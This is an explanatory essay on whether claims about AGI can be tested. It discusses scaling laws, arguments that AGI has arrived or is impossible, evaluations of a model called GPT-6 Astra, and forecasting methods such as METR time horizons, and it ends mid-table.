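The scaling hypothesis is that general learning methods will yield more cognitive ability when given more computation and data. It owes much to the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods using more computation had repeatedly beaten programs built on human expertise.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version is that a model's loss falls as a power law as computation increases. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that only the weak version is falsifiable, but that it is uninteresting by itself, unlike the strong version.

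If the constants are fixed in advance, the weak version would be false if the loss stopped falling or followed a different kind of curve. Otherwise, a supporter could respond to a flattening curve by choosing a larger *E* and saying that the model was already close to the irreducible loss. OpenAI also limits its statement of the law to "properly-trained" models, so a supporter could blame a bad result on the training. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast avoided the problem of adjustable constants by committing to a curve before the result was known.

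The strong version of the scaling hypothesis is an existence claim, like "unicorns exist", so failing to find an example doesn't refute it. If the next model gains no new ability, the one after it might. Supporters also expect abilities to arrive unpredictably, so no particular failure counts against the hypothesis.

The two versions are linked by the idea that a model can predict text well only by learning how the world behind the text works. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis. They quote Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality". The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law is a counterexample to the hypothesis as a universal rule, though language models may still learn a great deal about the world.

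One part of the strong version, the claim that abilities arrive unpredictably, can be refuted. Each good forecast of an ability counts against it. OpenAI's forecasts for HumanEval count against it only mildly, because they concerned an ability that smaller models already had to some degree.

### Naming the abilities in advance

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register exact predictions before training a model. Wei and colleagues partly met this standard when they named dozens of tasks that no model could yet do as prime candidates for emergence. But they did not say how many would emerge or how large a model would have to be to do them.

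Researchers could test a falsifiable version of the scaling hypothesis as follows. They choose 40 multiple-choice tasks, each with 200 four-option questions, on which every model in a family scores about 25%. They then train one more model by the same method with ten times the computation, and predict that it will score at least 45% on ten or more of the tasks. Luck alone would almost never raise a score that far. Someone who thinks that new abilities require a new design should expect the model to reach 45% on few or none of the tasks.

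The prediction has to name an amount of computation rather than a date. By 2028 developers will have changed their methods and data as well as their budgets, so success by then would not show that scale was responsible. Forecasts that extend trends in models' time horizons have the same problem. The size at which an ability appears also depends on the method. In one study, extra training on written instructions helped only models with about 68 billion weights, but another team soon got the same benefit in much smaller models of a different design.

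The scaling hypothesis can be tested if it names the abilities it predicts and the amount of computation they require. If the prediction fails, only that forecast is refuted, because a supporter can still say that a hundred times the computation would have been enough. It is then useful to ask, as Lakatos did of research programmes, whether the supporters' later forecasts succeed or the supporters keep raising the amount of computation they say is needed.

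Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine, a problem that naming the abilities doesn't solve. Apes probably needed to understand one another's minds to cooperate and compete, so there is reason to expect different tests of this skill to give consistent results in apes. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for.

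The suggestion that models' scores on such tests lack the necessary correlations overstates the objection, since Ilić and Gignac later found strong ones. Still, a forecast about test scores is easier to defend than one about "reasoning".

### A physics of learning

Even a perfect set of forecasts would leave open why the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues hope to answer questions like this with a theory they call learning mechanics, which would describe how training changes a network in roughly the way that physics describes how forces move objects. They identify five lines of work that point towards such a theory:

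| Line of work | An example of a result |
|---|---|
| Networks simple enough to solve exactly | A network with only linear steps learns the strongest patterns in its data first |
| Limits, such as infinitely wide networks | The scale of a network's output determines whether training reshapes its internal representations or hardly alters them |
| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls as a power law in computation, data and size |
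| Separating the effects of training settings | With the right scaling rule, the best learning rate for a narrow network also works for a wide one |
| Behaviour shared by many networks | Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical images from the same random noise |

One of the sharpest predictions concerns the learning rate, *η*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight, *w*, and has the shape of a bowl, ½sw², where *s* measures how sharply the bowl curves. Each step then changes *w* to

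w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w.

If *η* is 0.01 and *s* is 150, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so the weight jumps from side to side but settles at the bottom. If *s* is 250, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so the jumps get bigger. The boundary is *s* = 2/*η*, which is 200 here.

A real network has many weights and a far more complicated loss. Yet when researchers train typical networks on all their data at every step, the sharpest curvature tends to rise until it is close to 2/*η*, then stay there. The simple bowl explains why that value is the boundary, and later work explains why training usually doesn't diverge there. Anyone can test this by choosing a learning rate, calculating 2/*η* and measuring the curvature.

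One of Simon and colleagues' main assumptions is that finite networks approximate infinite ones. They say this would be false if a network's limited size gave it some general benefit that it couldn't get any other way.

The theory is still far from predicting reasoning. No one can reliably calculate the exponent *a* of a realistic scaling law from the data and the network's design, so developers have to measure it. Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as the approach "farthest from model psychology" and place the study of internal mechanisms between the two. They list ten open problems they expect the theory to solve within a decade, none of them about reasoning. If it does, we might be able to predict how quickly Astra's successor will learn but still not know whether it can follow a new carrying rule.

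### Regularities and laws

Critics object that scaling laws are only regularities in past experimental results, not laws of nature. The exponent changes with the data and the design of the network, and no deeper principle guarantees that the next model will follow the curve.

Simon and colleagues reply that many physical laws began the same way. Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm found simple relations in their measurements, and physicists explained them later. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses scaling laws because they are unexplained, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust a particular curve far beyond the data. Hooke's law holds for a spring until someone stretches it too far, and nobody can tell where that point is from measurements of small stretches alone.

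A regularity can hold for new observations and later fail. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. Uranus, discovered in 1781, fitted it well: the pattern predicted 19.6 times the Earth's distance, and the actual figure was 19.2. For Neptune, the pattern predicted 38.8, but the actual figure was about 30. Similarly, OpenAI's successful prediction for GPT-4 supports extending the scaling curve to models of that size trained in similar ways, but gives weaker support to extending it another ten-thousandfold.

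### What "scaling" refers to now

In Kaplan's work, scaling meant more pre-training. Pre-training was still the main source of GPT-4's ability on exams. OpenAI found that, on average, the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This training rewards correct answers rather than a lower average penalty on ordinary text, so a model could get better at solving equations while getting slightly worse at predicting web pages. L(C) doesn't describe this kind of training, and the gains from the training depend heavily on which problems developers choose.

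Developers can also add computation when the model answers, by letting it write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts. If each attempt at a programming problem succeeds independently with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. This is very useful if a program can check which attempt works, but otherwise someone still has to pick the right answer out of a hundred.

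Krajewski and colleagues also fitted an equation for this case, using both training computation and the number of attempts. On HumanEval, extra attempts reduced the failure rate faster for models trained with more computation. The equation's predictions for larger models and more attempts were off by about three points on average.

A graph of scores against training computation alone can therefore be misleading. For example, Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would appear as two different points, even though the amount of training was the same.

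The claims that scaling has stopped working and that it still works can both be true if the first is about pre-training and the second is about reinforcement learning. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis have not necessarily changed their position by turning to reinforcement learning and longer answers, since Sutton wrote about both learning and search from the start. But they can't use the pre-training curves as evidence for these methods. The accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss gives almost no information about what ten times as much reinforcement learning would do. To provide such evidence, developers would have to fit a new curve to smaller reinforcement learning runs and publish its prediction before the large run ends.

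## Claims that AGI has arrived or cannot be built

People who say that AGI already exists, or that nobody can ever build it, rarely name a test comparable to finishing a training run to check a scaling forecast. Their claims also depend on an assumption about what intelligence is, which they don't always state.

### The case for arrival

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case that AGI has arrived. The four researchers work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and *Nature* published their essay in February, seven months before Astra came out. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's report for the University of California, they reject the common demands that such a system be perfect, master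 every subject, work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

Their argument is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation: we accept the hypothesis that would best explain what we observe. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand us, so we judge by what they say and do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes the essay as saying that no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates, for machines as for people. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

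- **Turing-test level.** The system is literate and can hold a conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level.** It wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
- **Superhuman level.** It makes revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever do.

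They hold that language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The main rival hypothesis is that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and must fail on truly new problems. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a reader's collection of quotations from the essay, includes the charge that hypotheses which retreat each time a model succeeds show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Lakatos made a similar complaint about degenerating research programmes, and some sceptics deserve the charge. But a hypothesis can be right even if some of its supporters argue badly. Długosz and colleagues found two small models that seemed to depend on familiar wording, which gives some support to a narrow version of the hypothesis.

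### Does it matter how the answers are produced?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. Legg and Hutter would call such a table intelligent, so no test result can settle this disagreement.

Maudlin's other point, which matters more in practice, is that the best explanation has to fit everything we know, including who or what gave the answer. Suppose a person or model with general ability would solve a certain hard problem 60% of the time. A person without general ability would solve it perhaps 1% of the time, so a person's success favours general ability by 60 to 1. A language model without general ability might still solve it 30% of the time because its training text contained many similar problems, so the model's success favours general ability by only 2 to 1. It is therefore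 reasonable to ask for stronger evidence from a machine than from a person, though the difference shrinks as the problems become less like those in its training text.

Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a machine's performance alone could ever persuade him, and he said no. He would also want to know that the machine produces its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside a model, but they would need to know which similarities matter, which they could learn from an accepted theory of cognition.

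Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. He says we have no alternative explanation for people's cognitive behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. To establish that a system is AGI, he argues, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

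No program could meet that standard, because everything a program does follows from its code, its weights and its input. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but his test would exclude any machine whose workings we know. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't tell us how it predicts them. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace and alter the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to learn that it identifies Texas as a step towards naming Austin.

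Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus make a better version of the objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, because they describe a case where similar answers seem to come from different processes. In a 2025 experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the input described the evidence as uncertain.

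This finding is useful, but the difference showed up in the models' behaviour, so Chen and colleagues could accept it as evidence without changing their method. Marcus and his co-authors object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone, but they also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the original standards for AGI, and that definition measures only what an agent achieves.

Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* traces the argument that AGI has arrived to functionalism. It describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That assumption is closer to behaviourism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, so they can deny that a machine thinks if it only looks up its answers in a table.

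In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) distinguishes the question of what intelligence is from how we could tell that something has it. Chen and colleagues can answer the second question by treating behaviour purely as evidence. But they still need at least a partial answer to the first, because it determines which behaviour counts as evidence.

### Agency, bodies and continued learning

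Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues grant that current language models don't form independent goals, but say intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked.

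Conner found this answer much too quick. Someone who thinks that forming goals is part of *general* intelligence will say that the oracle has a narrower kind of intelligence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* adds that people who call these models AGI are confusing competence with agency. This criticism does not apply to Chen and colleagues, who accept that the models lack agency but deny that it matters.

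Chen and colleagues have more trouble with their definition. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, noticed that they begin with the tasks humans can do and then call it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that need a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. His example shows that a person can think brilliantly while barely able to move, but it doesn't establish whether "almost all cognitive tasks" includes finding your way round an unfamiliar kitchen.

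Learning is harder to set aside. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists acquiring new knowledge without destroying old knowledge among the problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve. Chen and colleagues answer a related objection, that models need far more data than children do, by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true once both players have reached that level, but people can also learn a new trade over six months. A model whose weights never change can do this only to the extent that notes and long inputs can replace new weights. Giving a model six months' work in an unfamiliar trade would test whether they can replace them well enough.

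### What would count against their view?

Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of never letting a success count, but they don't state any result that would show that a current model lacks general intelligence. They argue that made-up facts, slow learning, the lack of a body and the need for a prompt don't matter, and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They may be right on every point, but it is still fair to ask which failures they would count.

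Chen and colleagues could derive a test of their claim from their own definition. Outsiders could list several thousand cognitive tasks that most adults can do, without considering which ones models do well. Chen and colleagues would then name a model and its harness and give it 200 tasks drawn at random from the list. If "almost all" means 95%, a system that meets the definition should succeed on about 190 and would score below 180 less than 1% of the time. They could announce in advance that they would withdraw the claim if the model scored below 180.

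As published, the claim has a roughly defined term and a named rival with a different prediction. It is about "current LLMs" rather than a particular version and harness, and it has no failure condition. Its evidence also depends on the auxiliary assumption that the exam problems were new to the models.

Someone would still have to choose the list of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence with a human level marked on it. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the essay, similarly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. If this is right, the answer depends on the mix of tasks, as Majumdar argued. A theory that explained why these abilities go together would give us a reason to prefer one list to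 another.

### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

In September people were at least arguing about a named model. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, so the claim was Brockman's and then Huang's. To check it, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950, while stressing that none of them is generally accepted. Each test makes an assumption about intelligence, as these four do:

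| Test | What it assumes | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's Imitation Game | Conversation can reveal intelligence | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test: create something the designers can't account for | Intelligence requires originality | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Intelligence is learning new skills efficiently | Tested directly, with two very different scores |
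| Marcus–Brundage test: at least eight of ten varied tasks | General intelligence means breadth at a high level | No known success on any of the ten by any AI |

The last entry relies on Marcus's own statement. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes him as saying around the time of Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the tasks.

AGI Society also lists the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains that a machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Chen and colleagues would probably blame a failure on missing motor skills, but someone who thinks intelligence is mainly for acting in the physical world would take it as decisive evidence that the machine lacks general intelligence.

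Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports AGI Society's conclusion that the published evidence doesn't yet support calling Astra an AGI. The review separates direct tests of Astra from results of earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. It is right to do so, because Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested. The conclusion therefore leaves open whether Astra is an AGI.

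Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra by whether it can learn, collaborate and build tools, according to Diario TI. Forrester's analysts admit that Astra retains what it learns for only one session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. Astra could meet Forrester's definition of AGI and still fail the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires a highly autonomous system.

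Forrester also accuses critics of moving the goalposts, saying that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, some of which it thinks are closer to tests of superintelligence. The tasks may well be too hard for a test of human-level ability. But Marcus and Miles Brundage made their bet on them at the end of 2024, so they did not design the list to exclude Astra.

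Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered a bet of his own in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If Astra could do 95% of the things an eight-year-old can do, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 of them picked at random, so Walsh would almost certainly win. His bet is a fair test of the claim he was answering, that Astra matches *all* human abilities, but it can't distinguish a system that does almost everything from one that does much less.

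Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is an AGI because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a good reason to withhold judgement, since it counts equally against saying that Astra is an AGI and saying that it isn't.

Theories also differ on whether the resources used to produce an answer matter. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) proposed comparing a machine with a human who makes the same demands on energy and space. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while people received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. This difference matters a great deal if intelligence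 is what a system can achieve with limited resources, as resource-rational accounts suggest, but is irrelevant if intelligence is what a system can achieve regardless of the resources it uses.

### A proof that AGI is out of reach?

In a 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They argue that finding the right program is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows explosively as situations get more complex. They don't assume that the mind does anything a computer can't.

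They represent human behaviour as a distribution *D* of pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person does in it. The learner can draw examples from *D* and must produce a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, that satisfies

P[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of those that count as human-like in that situation. The fraction is the score for choosing at random, and *ε* is a small margin above it. If one of two possible behaviours is human-like, the program only has to do noticeably better than 50%. This is a very low standard for AGI, so a proof that no practical method can meet it would be remarkable.

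The proof is a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another by using a solver for the first to solve the second. The input to the second problem is strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some program no longer than *K* predicts every label, or no program of that length does much better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem of this kind is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

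Now suppose that someone had a fast learner for human behaviour:

1. We tell the learner that each string is a "situation" and its label is what a person did.
2. The learner returns a program.
3. We test the program on 1,000 new strings. If it gets 600 right, a short rule exists. If it gets about 500 right, there is no such rule.

The learner would thus give us a fast solution to the NP-hard problem. Since we believe there isn't one, there can't be such a learner either.

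Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), finds the flaw in the first step. The proof requires a learner that works for *any* distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including ones whose strings and labels have nothing to do with people, but the original paper's abstract and informal introduction are about the distribution of human behaviour.

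A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases we care about. Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest tour of every set of cities, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest tour visits them in order around it. The proof also uses no fact about human beings, so if the inference from it were sound, we could replace "what a person did" with "the correct label for this photograph" and prove that no program can learn to recognise cats, which programs already do.

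Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the patterns that a particular learning method favours, since these determine which data it can learn from. The no-free-lunch theorems raise the same difficulty because they also count possibilities that a real learner never faces. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

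To repair the impossibility argument, someone would have to show that human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the worst case. An accepted theory of cognition could settle whether it is. If behaviour comes from a few fixed mechanisms and a body of learned knowledge, as ACT-R implies, it has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. The impossibility claim might survive if behaviour is more like the output of a good cipher, whose patterns a learner cannot feasibly find.

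Centaur predicts people's choices in its experiments well above chance, so at least that part of human behaviour has learnable structure. One finished system can't refute van Rooij and her colleagues, though, because their claim is about how fast the computation needed for learning grows with the size of the problem. Their theorem needs no experiment, but their conclusion about AGI does. They state it in unusually precise terms but don't specify a task or problem size at which learning should fail, and it depends on an auxiliary assumption about human behaviour that nobody has checked.

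### Can mathematics model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible because of the limits of mathematics rather than limits on computing time. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a changing environment, and mathematics can model such systems only partially. They conclude that no program will reproduce that system's behaviour.

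The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

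In machine learning, a low training error guarantees a low error later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps producing new distributions, so the guarantee never holds.

Their own example counts against them, because the gamble is non-ergodic but a coin and two numbers describe it completely. Someone who had only seen players with $50 to $200 could work out the rule and apply it correctly to a player with $1 million. Landgrebe and Smith say the simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes a system impossible to model, and they need to identify the property that does.

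Landgrebe and Smith also treat the lack of a guarantee that a network will handle new data as if it meant certain failure. Someone who learned to drive in a quiet village has no guarantee of coping in Naples, but many such drivers do. One contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion points out that in a high-dimensional space, virtually everything a network does on new inputs counts as extrapolation. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that these systems fail on new data, we should expect networks to fail almost all the time.

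Landgrebe and Smith answer critics more convincingly when they reject bad arguments for AGI. Some critics cite the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this doesn't show that training will find the right network. Others argue that the brain is a physical system and that a universal computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the claim about universal computers is only a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle.

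They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment. But a doctor's life is also one such path. An exact simulation of the doctor could diagnose patients as well as the doctor does, and neither would need to forecast an open environment to do so.

An AGI might also not be a model of a brain, just as a calculator adds without modelling a person doing arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, and they point out that drugs and diseases affecting part of the brain can impair thinking. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but a theory of cognition would have to settle whether everything that thinks needs similar ones. Marr's distinction between what a device computes and how it does so suggests that similar parts may not be necessary.

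Landgrebe and Smith say clearly that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis. One benchmark they discuss is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. In February 2026 OpenAI reported auditing 138 of its problems and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct code. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions, probably because these had leaked into the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that the benchmark overstated ability, but only the leak would raise scores, since tests that reject correct code lower them.

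Only an actual AGI could refute Landgrebe and Smith's main claim, that AGI cannot be built, but they also make a prediction that we could test sooner. They expect machines to fail tests that are constantly renewed and made from non-ergodic data that developers can't train on, because machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, the reason Landgrebe and Smith give is false, because Koplow and colleagues' random formulas were new and models solved some of the short ones. They also cite models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi in *The Illusion of Thinking*, but that puzzle has fixed, explicit rules. By their own classification it is not a complex system, so failures on it are not evidence about whether machines can deal with complex systems.

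Landgrebe and Smith could reply that formulas have fixed rules too, and that only open-ended situations count. The prediction would then need a task and a score. For example, a named model could have 300 hour-long typed conversations with strangers about that week's news, and people could have another 300. Judges who don't know which speakers are machines would mark every reply that misses the point. Landgrebe and Smith could predict that the model will miss the point at least twice as often as the people. They would have to agree beforehand that these conversations are non-ergodic, because otherwise they could explain away a model's success by saying the conversations were too regular to count.

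## Forecasting AGI without an agreed theory

People who think AGI is possible but doesn't exist yet often predict when it will arrive. A date makes a claim easier to refute, but to choose one, a forecaster has to decide what would count as AGI, how today's test scores relate to it, and whether those scores will keep rising as they have.

An accepted theory of cognition could help with each of these decisions. If cognitive scientists agreed on the parts a general intelligence needs, a forecaster could check which ones current models lack and estimate how long each would take to build. Without such a theory, forecasters put something else in its place:

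| Method | What stands in for a theory |
|---|---|
| Extending a trend in test scores | The assumption that the tests measure what matters, and a chosen score that counts as arrival |
| Comparing machines with the brain | The assumption that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, or as evolution |
| Looking at past technologies | The assumption that AGI is about as hard as other ambitious inventions |
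| Asking experts | Whatever theory each expert privately holds |

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

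P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and *b* measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who knew the code might have needed much less time.

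In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After adding more long tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours". A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

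| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300 days | March 2027 |
| 131 days | about 440 days | July 2027 |
| 196.5 days | about 665 days | March 2028 |

The date moves by a year depending on which past models the forecaster includes in the trend.

The forecast also depends on how reliable the model has to be. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in about 14 months. But few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, and at the same rate it would take about 23 months to reach a working month.

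The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take 17 months to reach a working month from 8.5 hours, and six months from 55 hours.

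Each doubling of a model's time horizon may not reflect the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that tasks get harder for models by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes, so a model's horizon could double almost four times in that range while the model improved very little. This might explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, but not the growth since, because OpenAI's o3 was already above that range in 2025, at about 110 minutes.

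METR replaced its task suite in November. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

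score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise. Suppose *a* is 0.2. A model with a capability of 160 should score 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and 12% on one with a difficulty of 170. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests.

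The index can still measure progress after models max out one benchmark, because Epoch can add harder ones. But it assumes that one number can summarise a model, and benchmark scores can rise together for reasons other than a shared general ability. The scale also has no human reference point. According to Epoch, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the recent trend is about 14 points a year. At that rate a model would score 200 in early 2029, but nobody knows what such a model could do.

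### Brains and past technologies

Before these trends existed, forecasters had to use other evidence. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the brain in a 2020 draft report to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For a low estimate of the computation needed to train such an AI, she took the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations. For a high estimate, she took the computation in all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations.

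The high estimate is 10¹⁷ times the low one. If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, they would need 28 years to get from the low estimate to the high one. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between and got a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. With a theory of learning, she could have determined which comparison was relevant, or that none of them was.

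In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what we should expect if we knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI. In his approach, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

1 / (n + 1/p),

where *p* is the chance of success we would have given the first year. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, there had been 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. If *p* is 1/300, a value Davidson based partly on how often other ambitious research efforts succeed, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4%. If *p* is 1/2, as in a classic rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, it is 20%. Davidson raised his own estimate to 8% after allowing for the growth in computation and other considerations.

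This method counts a year in which models improve enormously but fall short of AGI as one more failure. Impressive demonstrations are therefore unlikely to mislead forecasters who use it, but their forecasts are also slow to reflect real progress.

### Forecasts of different things

Expert forecasts of AGI range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because the experts are not forecasting the same event:

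| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes a list of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
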